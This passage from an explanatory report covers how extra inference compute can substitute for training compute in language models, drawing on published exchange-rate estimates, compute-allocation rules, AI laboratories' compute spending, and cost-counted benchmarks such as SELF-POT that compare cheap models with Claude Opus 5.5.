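The last column shows which way a developer could trade training compute against inference compute. In 2023, developers were already choosing model sizes that kept training compute low, and they were not pruning. Changing the model size or pruning could therefore reduce inference compute but not training compute. To reduce training compute, they had to use more search, more samples or longer reasoning.

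From these results, Villalobos and Atkinson drew rules of thumb for models like GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Training saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that depend on specific facts or narrow skills such as rhyming | about 10 times | 10–100 times |
| Tasks that involve a sequence of steps or split into easier parts | about 100 times | 100–1,000 times |
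| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000–10,000 times | 100,000–1,000,000 times |

The last of these rates had been observed only in programming and formal mathematics. It rests mainly on AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem. On the fitted curve, increasing a small model's inference compute by three or four orders of magnitude could replace up to two orders of magnitude of training compute. When accuracy was close to perfect, six orders of magnitude of inference could replace four of training.

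Villalobos and Atkinson warn that this result extrapolates the curve over twice the range of the data. Their figure for the training compute saved is three orders of magnitude in the summary table but four in the discussion. On an easier set of mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off as the number of samples increased, even when a single correct sample was enough for a problem to count as solved. They suspect that AlphaCode's performance would also level off with enough samples, and they have low confidence in the largest figures.

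Extra inference can replace much less training compute when the system can submit only a few answers. AlphaCode filtered its programs and submitted ten, and solved a problem if any of the ten was correct. Beyond a certain number of samples, performance stopped improving because the filter sometimes discarded the correct programs. With this limit on submissions, extra inference could replace at most 1 order of magnitude of training compute, and doing so took 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Most real tasks are closer to this case, since few have an easy and reliable way to check answers.

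Combining two techniques can extend the span. In Hex, the combined span of model scaling and tree search was close to the sum of their separate spans. Villalobos and Atkinson expect less elsewhere, because techniques interfere with each other when they work in the same way, as search and resampling do by calling the model repeatedly. They put the realistic total at two to three orders of magnitude when answers are hard to check. Training compute grew by roughly two orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so extra inference might give a developer an early look at the next generation's abilities on some tasks.

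Later work sometimes simplifies this result. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson a one-for-one trade, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. But Villalobos and Atkinson found that saving an order of magnitude of either usually takes more than an order of magnitude of the other, and that the trade works only within a limited span. Replacing 99% of a model's training compute takes 100 times the inference compute at one for one, but 1,000 times if each order of magnitude of training saved takes 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference.

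### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They took improvements that researchers had already published and asked how much extra training would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and an unaided model would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

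CEG = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means the technique helps as much as using five times the training compute. Inference compute in this table is given as a multiple of what the same model uses without the technique.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on some others | 5–50 times |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
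| Verifier that picks from 100 candidates | over 26 on grade-school mathematics | 200 times |
| LATS, a coding agent that uses tree search | over 10 on HumanEval | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text, plus majority voting | over 6 on two science and mathematics sets, over 2,000 on two harder ones | over 16 times, over 64 times |
| Training a verifier on individual steps instead of final answers | about 8 on a mathematics benchmark | no increase |
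| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | no increase |

For Tree of Thoughts, they found too little data to estimate a gain.

These inference costs overstate what it takes to replace a larger model, because the larger model also costs more per answer. By the 2N rule, three of Davidson and colleagues' comparisons come out as follows:

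| Smaller model | Larger model it beats | Training saved | Inference compared with the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6B, verifier and 100 samples | GPT-3 175B, one answer | 26 times | about 7 times as much |
| PaLM 62B, chain of thought | PaLM 540B, direct answer | 9 times | about the same |
| AlphaCode 300M, a million samples | AlphaCode 9B, a thousand samples | 100 times | about 33 times as much |

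All three rates are better than one for one, which is more favourable than Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb. The AlphaCode comparison uses the same experiments from which they got 1 for 1.45, so exchange rates of this kind are rough.

These comparisons may also overstate how much training compute inference can replace. PaLM 540B was trained on too little text for its size, so its extra training compute improved it less than it could have. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought in a more recent family of models. The first two comparisons also apply the technique only to the smaller model. If both models use it, the larger one does better again, often by a wider margin than when neither does, since chain of thought tends to help large models most.

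The measure breaks down when extra training barely improves a benchmark, because even a modest technique appears to be worth an enormous amount of training. For fine-tuning with majority voting on the MATH problems, a simple fitted trend gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their results from this method implausibly high. The measure has no meaning for tasks that the unaided model can't attempt, such as those that require web browsing. Researchers may also choose benchmarks on which their technique does well. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think that together the estimates show a typical benefit equal to one or two orders of magnitude more training compute.

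### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared training and inference at equal total compute, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and 500 problems from the MATH set. They drew 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model was right. These groups predicted how much extra inference would help better than the difficulty levels that people had assigned to the problems.

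They then tested two ways to use the extra compute. One used a process reward model, either to choose among complete samples or to guide a step-by-step search. The other used a version of the model they had fine-tuned to revise its own work, with up to four earlier attempts in its context. Revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones at the next attempt, so the system had to pick the best answer from the whole sequence by voting or with a verifier.

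The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. On the two easiest groups of problems, search got worse as the budget grew, probably because it found solutions that exploited the reward model's mistakes. On the third and fourth groups, search beat independent sampling. Repeatedly revising one answer worked well on easy problems, but harder ones often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. On the hardest group, none of the methods that used the reward model made much progress.

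Snell and colleagues matched the usual best-of-N approach with as little as a quarter of the compute by choosing the method separately for each difficulty group, for example using 64 answers instead of 256. This comparison excludes the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. They generated 2,048 answers per problem for that estimate, eight times their largest search budget.

For the comparison with training, they took a model with about 14 times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text. Suppose the small model uses X FLOP in training and Y FLOP in answering all its questions once. A model M times larger uses M times as much of both. The small model can spend the difference on inference, multiplying Y by a factor k, and the budgets are equal when

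M(X + Y) = X + kY.

Let R be the number of tokens the model writes over its lifetime for every token of training text. Since training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference 2N, X/Y equals 3/R, which gives

k = M + 3(M − 1) / R.

Snell and colleagues tested three values of R. With M = 14, they allow the small model the following:

| Tokens written per training token (R) | Small model's inference as a share of its training, at one answer per question | Extra inference it can afford (k) |
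|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 26% | 63 times |
| 22 | 730% | 16 times |

Training a small model instead of a large one saves enough compute for hundreds of samples per question if the model answers few questions. Under heavy use, the saving per question shrinks, and the small model can generate little more than the 14 samples that take as much compute as one answer from the large model.

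When R was low, extra inference generally did better than the larger model on the easy and medium groups, and sometimes on the fourth group. The larger model did better on the hardest problems, and as R increased, it did better on easier ones too. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Even with a perfect verifier, the value of extra samples depends heavily on how difficult the problem is for the small model. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 16 samples are almost certain to include a correct answer. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1.6% with 16 samples, 6% with 63, and 23% with 258. A larger model that gets such a problem right 10% of the time is therefore the better choice unless R is very low. If the small model succeeds only once in 100,000 tries, even 258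 samples give it a 0.3% chance. Training can raise the success rate of each attempt, which extra sampling leaves unchanged.

Several features of the experiment favoured inference. The larger model gave a single answer, without search, revision or voting. Snell and colleagues enlarged only the model and not its training text, which is probably not the best use of extra training compute. They chose the small model's method by grouping problems using the correct answers, which a real user would not have. They also measured the search budget in generated answers, which appears to leave out the reward model's compute. The larger model still won on the hardest problems, so that result is fairly convincing, but the wins for inference on easier problems are less secure.

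### Tasks that stay out of reach

Extra inference can fail to solve a problem for three different reasons.

Reasoning for longer can't give a model facts it never saw in training, which is why Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that depend on specific facts from their rules of thumb. Tools can supply missing facts. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to call a question-answering system and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of its training compute.

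The second is a success rate so low that no budget covers the attempts needed. Snell and colleagues' hardest group of questions is one example, and the early versions of AlphaProof that could not match the final one even with vastly more search are another. The third is the accuracy ceiling of an imperfect verifier or a vote, which more samples can't raise.

These limits depend on both the model and the task. The hardest fifth of the MATH problems was hard for PaLM 2-S*, but a better-trained model may solve many of them at the first attempt. More training therefore changes which tasks can benefit from extra inference. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found this on a small scale, with models trained on records of human games and tested on puzzles. For each model size, more pre-training improved the success rate with both one attempt and 16, and the models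 with more pre-training were still ahead after fine-tuning.

### Checks on newer models

All the exchange rates so far come from models that developers had not trained to reason at length. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general picture, but it measures the rate less carefully than Snell and colleagues did.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the most direct check. The post, written during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines whether extra inference could undermine legal limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped published test results by estimated training compute and number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to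 reach 70% on the GPQA science questions.

According to the post, replacing 1 order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but its own token counts give a ratio of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2, but their range is in FLOP and the post's figures are in tokens. Models with less training are often smaller, so each of their tokens takes less compute. If parameters and training text grew in step, models with a tenth of the training compute would be about three times smaller, and the rate in FLOP would be only about 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference for 1 of training.

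This comparison has other weaknesses. The groups mix models from different years and developers, so better algorithms may account for some of the gap. The training compute for most closed models is an outside estimate. Scores also levelled off at high token counts in every release period, but that pattern comes from comparing different models, so it does not show that any one model stops improving with more tokens. The data also leave out repeated sampling.

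Even so, very large substitutions look impractical at this rate. Ord has worried that extra inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At the rates in the post, closing that thousandfold gap in training compute would take roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, if the trade continued that far, which the levelling-off suggests it would not.

Ruiloba Portilla also puts the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models at about 10 on GPQA, MATH and a mock version of the AIME. Ord estimates that early reasoning models cost about 30 times as much per answer. Together, these figures imply that it takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference to replace one order of magnitude of training compute, though they come from different models and tests.

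A cleaner comparison in the same post uses two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train, but uses only 5.1 billion active parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks, which agrees with Snell and colleagues' result. These results suggest that on hard tasks, the model with more training also gains more from extra inference, which conflicts with the post's conclusion that inference is a better substitute for training on such tasks. These estimates are rough, since each comes from just two effort settings.

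*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) follows a single model through its training to avoid differences between models. The researchers tested checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint grade-school math problems with a worked solution that contained a deliberate error. They then added the word "Wait," to prompt the model to reconsider, and added it twice so that weaker checkpoints could catch up.

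Later checkpoints needed less inference compute to solve a given number of problems. All the checkpoints are the same size, so the reduction must come from generating fewer tokens rather than from using less compute per token. The study plots this trade-off but gives no numerical rate, and it leaves out one checkpoint as an outlier. It also tests a narrow skill, recovering from a planted error, in a model not trained in long reasoning. The results therefore support the direction of the trade-off but can't confirm the size of the earlier estimates.

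## How should a developer divide compute between training and inference?

Many combinations of training and inference perform equally well, and the cheapest one depends on how much people will use the model. Over its lifetime, a model needs

total compute = 6ND + 2N × t × k × Q,

where t is the number of tokens per answer, k the number of samples per question and Q the number of questions. The number of parameters, N, appears in both terms, so a larger model costs more to train and more to run. The amount of training text, D, appears only in the first. For simplicity, the formula leaves out prompts and any verifier.

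### A break-even point

Suppose a developer can choose between two systems that perform equally well. Option A is the model from the first worked example, which writes 100 answers to each question. Option B is trained with ten times as much compute, with N and D each √10 times larger, and answers each question once.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10¹¹ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Training tokens | 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
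| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Answers of 1,000 tokens per question | 100 | 1 |
| Inference compute per question (FLOP) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Option B takes 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP more to train but saves 1.94 × 10¹⁶ FLOP on each question, so it uses less compute overall beyond about 2.8 billion questions. The example assumes that 1 order of magnitude of training compute replaces 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which is within the range of measured exchange rates.

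Option A would need about 280 trillion tokens to answer 2.8 billion questions. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed the company generated 100 billion tokens a day. Generating the answers would take more than seven years at that rate, but less than three days at the 1.2 billion tokens a second that Google now claims.

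The break-even point depends heavily on how many samples A needs to match B:

| Samples per question in option A | Option B is cheaper beyond |
|---|---|
| 3 | never |
| 10 | 39 billion questions |
| 100 | 2.8 billion questions |
| 1,000 | 270 million questions |

Three answers from the small model take less compute than one from the large model, so in that case B never recovers its training compute.

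### The case for roughly equal spending

At 2.8 billion questions, options A and B each take 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, with A using 90% of it on inference and B using 97% on training. A model between the two would need much less. If training compute can replace samples at the same rate all the way from A to B, a model with 2.9 times A's training compute would need about 12 samples per question. Its total would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what A or B takes.

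Epoch AI derives a general rule for finding this cheapest point. Suppose saving β orders of magnitude of training compute takes α orders of magnitude more inference. Starting from training compute T and inference compute I, the developer can then move to any pair

T × 10^(−βx) and I × 10^(αx)

without changing performance. At the cheapest pair, a small change in x leaves the total unchanged, which requires αI = βT. The best share for training is therefore α / (α + β). At an exchange rate of one for one, training and inference should each get half. At 1 for 1.5, as in the example, training should get 60%, and at 1 for 2 it should get two-thirds.

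The best split between training and inference compute does not depend much on the exact rate at which one replaces the other. The two amounts would differ by more than a factor of ten only if one order of magnitude of training compute replaced more than ten orders of magnitude of inference compute, or less than a tenth of one. Published estimates are far from both extremes. The rate needs to hold only near the developer's current position, not over the whole tradeoff curve.

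The rule of splitting compute about equally between training and inference only works if a developer can trade one for the other. A developer who has already used every known way to reduce inference compute may still need most of their compute for inference, and Epoch AI considers this the most likely way for the rule to fail. The rule can also fail when there is little inference to do. Someone who wants answers to only a thousand hard questions can't cut training compute to match the small amount used for inference, because below a certain amount of training, no number of samples is enough.

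Epoch AI also assumes that developers know future demand, and it ignores that a FLOP costs more for inference, which uses chips less efficiently, and tends to cost less when bought later. If an inference FLOP costs a fixed multiple of a training FLOP, the same derivation still works, but it gives the best division of money instead of FLOP. Demand is harder to deal with, since a developer has to choose a model's size before anyone has used it.

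### Smaller models, trained for longer

Option B enlarged the model and its training text by the same factor. Only the larger model increases the compute needed for each answer, so a developer who expects heavy use should put more of the extra training compute into additional text. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated how much more in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*.

They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

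loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and the other letters are constants fitted to hundreds of training runs. For a given training budget, the usual rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens of text per parameter gives the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise the total compute for training and lifetime inference. The solution has no neat formula, so they found it numerically.

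In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text reaches the same quality and saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17% of total compute. By the 2N rule, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP at inference, so the longer training must add about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP. The more tokens the developer expects to process, the further the model should shrink. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens, the developer should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. With only 100 billion tokens of use, the best replacement for a 7-billion-parameter model still has 6 billion parameters.

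The same law gives a third choice in the break-even example. With the published Chinchilla constants, a model of option A's size would reach option B's loss if trained on about 150 trillion tokens. That takes 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50% more than training B, but each answer then takes a third as much compute as B's. The compute saved on answers would match the extra training compute after about 67 billion questions.

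Such a model would be trained on about 1,500 tokens per parameter, while the experiments behind the Chinchilla law mostly used fewer than 100. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried. They found no support for an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can never match the loss of a Chinchilla-size model, however much text it is trained on. They trained only the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and none of the larger ones above 1,000.

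Sardana and colleagues also found that the law overestimates the benefit of very long training when it is fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of text. Their savings estimates use the original Chinchilla constants, so they are probably somewhat too high, as is the estimated benefit of the third choice above. Developers still train models this way. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

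Measuring in dollars instead of FLOP can strengthen the case for small models. At 2 trillion tokens of inference, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the best alternative of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak arithmetic speed in training and 1% when generating answers. A busy service does much better than 1% (PaLM was measured at 14–33%), so 36% is close to a worst case.

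### Choosing a model that will be sampled many times

Sardana and colleagues count all the tokens a model processes, but they don't allow for extra samples making its answers better. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add that benefit to the Chinchilla law:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b + G / k^c.

Here the loss is based on pass@k. A second version of their method predicts pass@k directly, using an estimated spread of difficulty across questions.

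Both versions fix a training budget of 6ND and an inference budget of 2Nk per token of answer. A model half the size therefore gets twice as many samples. This setup determines which model makes the best use of the two budgets, but not how to divide a single budget between training and inference.

Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 small models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both, the recommended models are much smaller than under the Chinchilla rule and are trained on far more text. To test this, the team trained 21 such "overtrained" models and predicted their results from the other 85. The first version's predictions were off by 2.8% and the second's by 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated performance.

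The team then compared real models at equal budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for inference. The sample counts below follow from the 2Nk formula.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model by the Chinchilla approach |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M parameters, 27 samples) | 27.3% (455M, 2 samples) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37M, 27 samples) | 18.4% (901M, 1 sample) |
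| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M, 12 samples) | 5.8% (901M, 1 sample) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M, 7 samples) | 0.07% (611M, 2 samples) |

The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks. They still scored higher after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training data, though sometimes by a smaller margin, such as 67% to 58% on one set of science questions. The recommended overtraining was less extreme with fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

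Some of these comparisons unfairly favor the small models. On five of the eight tasks, the Chinchilla model had 901 million parameters. By the 6ND rule, the training budget allows only about 5 tokens per parameter at that size, far short of 20. LAMBADA is a fairer test because its 455-million-parameter Chinchilla model got about 21 tokens per parameter, and the overtrained model still won by a wide margin.

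Pass@k also assumes a perfect verifier, and with an imperfect one, 27 samples from a weak model would be less useful. The tasks were simple, and the forecasts extend to training runs about 400,000 times larger than any in the experiment. On difficult mathematics problems, Snell and colleagues had found that a larger model beat a smaller one with extra samples. The result therefore supports training small models for longer when they will be used many times on easy, checkable questions, but it provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

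### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI's overall split is close to what the equal-spending rule predicts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), reported figures suggest that the company divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). In 2024, R&D got the larger share.

But R&D includes much more than training the models that a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange:

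| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates have wide margins. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

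If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about 5% of its total compute, compared with about 50% for inference. Whether this fits the equal-spending rule depends on whether experiments count as training. They are a one-time cost that can improve every later answer, which is a reason to count them. But the measured exchange rates cover only the compute used to train a particular model, and a dollar spent on experiments may replace more or less inference than a dollar spent on training. OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference is therefore weak evidence for the rule.

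Anthropic leans more towards R&D. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down its costs:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
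| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The share of Anthropic's compute that went to serving paying customers fell from 44% to 27%, although revenue grew 14-fold. Anthropic says in the filing that customers want more compute than it has available, so the split reflects a choice about how to ration chips.

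Rapid growth also raises R&D's share of compute in any single year. Suppose a company develops each model a year before customers use it, and each generation gets four times as much compute as the last. Even if it uses equal compute for R&D and inference over each model's life, 80% of its compute in any one year goes to R&D, because it is already developing the next, larger model. Anthropic's compute bill grew almost fourfold in a year, and at least two-thirds of it went to R&D and internal use, which is not far from the 80% in this example. OpenAI's computing power also grew about fourfold in 2025. By the same reasoning, its even split would mean that it uses considerably more compute for inference than for R&D over a model's life.

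Company accounts don't separate training from inference cleanly. Anthropic's R&D figure includes the cost of running Claude for its own staff. Reinforcement learning also counts as R&D, though much of its compute is inference, used to generate answers for the model to learn from.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute bills are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute at $16 billion in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. More than half of that, $9.9 billion, came in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127%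 to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Part of the increase came from $5 billion of capacity that Anthropic secured through short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic manages its chips as a single pool and can move them between research and customers as demand changes. A finished model is harder to adjust, because its number of parameters determines how much compute every answer takes. If demand is higher than expected, a developer can buy more chips or train a smaller replacement, but it can't recover the compute it used to train a model that was too large.

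## What is left of the gains when every call is charged?

The developer decides how much training a model gets, but users pay for inference. A user who wants better answers can run a cheap model several times, or pay more per token for a stronger model that answers once. To compare these options fairly, an evaluator has to count the cost of every model call, report it in money alongside accuracy, and test the stronger model too.

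Checking an answer can take as much compute as writing one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in one trial a model used 58,173 output tokens to critique a solution, all of them reasoning except for a 255-character comment. They also list seven earlier studies that used a judge or scoring model, only two of which counted that model's calls against the budget.

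Estimating a model's cost from its active parameters can mislead. Kapoor and colleagues report that in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's developer, which counted active parameters, had shown the two as about equally expensive. Prices also change, so evaluators should publish token counts alongside costs so that anyone can recalculate the costs later.

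The test also has to resemble real use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, presents all the questions about a book at once, so a model that reads the whole book processes it only once. There, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads everything. Kapoor and colleagues found that when users ask their questions one at a time, it costs less than a twentieth as much, with about the same accuracy.

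### Simple baselines from 2024

Kapoor and colleagues' test of coding agents on HumanEval showed that cost matters even to researchers who only want to find the best design. The three elaborate agents, LATS, Reflexion and LDB, all cost more than calling GPT-4 again after a failure. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more without being clearly more accurate.

Another baseline started with a small Llama model and moved to a more expensive model only after a failure. It was more accurate than LDB running on GPT-3.5, at less than half the cost. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with baselines like these on HumanEval, so it was still unclear whether planning and reflection helped. HumanEval's problems are short and easy, and the researchers acknowledge that elaborate agents may do better on harder ones.

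### Five cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang and colleagues applied this kind of accounting to recent reasoning models in a benchmark called SELF-POT. Earlier studies had compared small and large models at equal FLOP, mostly on mathematics. SELF-POT compares them by dollar cost on 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems from the contest site AtCoder, 160 workflows in simulated apps, and 30 command-line tasks. The team fixed the task set before testing any of the methods on it.

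Five low-priced models attempted the tasks in up to four ways:

| Method | Mathematics and programming | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | answer once | 1 times |
| Parallel@2 | answer twice, and let a simple rule keep one | 2 times |
| Parallel@4 | answer three times, then read all three and pick one | 4 times |
| Revise@4 | answer, critique the answer, and revise it if the critique finds fault | 4 times |

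The reference was a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive Anthropic model. A direct answer could be up to 131,072 tokens long, so the cheap models already had room for long reasoning traces in one call. SELF-POT measures what further calls add to such an answer.

These are the accuracy and the average cost per problem in mathematics:

| Model | Direct | Cost | Parallel@4 | Cost |
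|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | $0.103 | not run | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | $0.051 | 86.7% | $0.176 |
| GLM-5 | 65.0% | $0.175 | 68.3% | $0.618 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.3% | $0.026 | 58.3% | $0.096 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 51.7% | $0.048 | 50.0% | $0.156 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.7% | $0.038 | 45.0% | $0.151 |

Extra inference helped four of the five models, and Flash gained the most, going from 46 to 52 problems out of 60. But Opus solved 57 with one answer per problem, for less money.

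Opus costs $20 per million output tokens and Flash costs $1.20, about a seventeenth as much, but Opus makes up most of the difference by writing less. The costs per problem imply about 5,000 output tokens for Opus and 43,000 for Flash, ignoring the short prompts. One answer from Opus therefore costs only about as much as two from Flash, so sampling dozens of answers from Flash would cost far more than asking Opus once. GLM-5 also costs less per token than Opus, yet a single answer from it cost 70% more than one from Opus.

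At least one of Flash's three answers was correct on 54 problems, so even a perfect judge would have left it three problems behind Opus.

These costs use DeepSeek's peak price. Off-peak, Flash costs about half as much, and Parallel@4 comes to $0.088 per problem. That is less than Opus costs, and Yang and colleagues count it as a useful option for someone who will accept lower accuracy. But a user could get the same expected accuracy, 86.7%, for about $0.068 per problem by sending a random 6 of every 11 problems to Opus and having Flash answer the rest once. When Kapoor and colleagues compare agents, they likewise don't consider a system a good buy if a random mixture of two others does as well for less.

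Using a judge added little over a majority vote. With the same three Flash answers, voting solved 50 problems, compared with 52 for the judge, and cost 18% less. Across the five models, judging produced 185 correct submissions from 292 sets of answers and voting produced 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voting can hardly help when there are only two answers, because a tie goes to the first, and the mathematics scores for Parallel@2 barely changed.

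Revision made almost no difference either. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had enough room in their context windows for the full critique. In 320 attempts at mathematics and programming problems, revision corrected two wrong submissions and made two correct ones wrong. One change in each direction came from a reply that ran out of tokens, not from rewriting.

Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. Flash's gain of six mathematics problems with none lost is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons with direct answers, though it would be fairly unlikely by chance if it were the only comparison. Five results are significant after correction, and four of them are losses. Repeating the study would not be very expensive, since the model calls cost about $550 in total.

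In programming, the cheaper model, Flash, matched the more expensive Opus without extra inference. Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with one attempt each, at $0.013 per problem, while Opus solved 93 at $0.028. But six of Opus's seven failures were programs that used numpy, a common numerical library missing from the grading system. After Yang and colleagues installed it, Opus also solved 99.

### How a missing choice became a loss

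The other four models had room to improve in programming, and Parallel@2 helped all of them. It keeps whichever program passes more of the public sample tests printed with each problem. This added 15 points for GLM-5 and 4 to 6 points for the other three, at about twice the cost of a direct answer.

Parallel@4 produced 376 correct submissions out of 500 across the five models, compared with 419 for direct answers, a loss of 8.6 percentage points, even though it added a third program and a judge. Yet at least one of the programs was correct in 457 of the 500 cases.

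Most of the loss came from the way the test software handled failures. If the model did not name a usable choice, the software submitted nothing, and the grader marked the problem wrong. In 56 of the 61 cases where the direct answer was correct and Parallel@4 failed, the record contained no valid choice. In 359 cases, every recorded program was correct, so any choice would have been correct, but the software submitted a correct program in only 315.

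Yang and colleagues then applied other rules to the stored programs. One rule submitted the first non-empty program whenever the judge gave no usable choice. Another used the public examples instead of the judge.

| Model | Direct | Judge, no fallback | Judge with fallback | Public examples, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
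| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| GLM-5 | 66 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| Total out of 500 | 419 | 376 | 437 | 453 |

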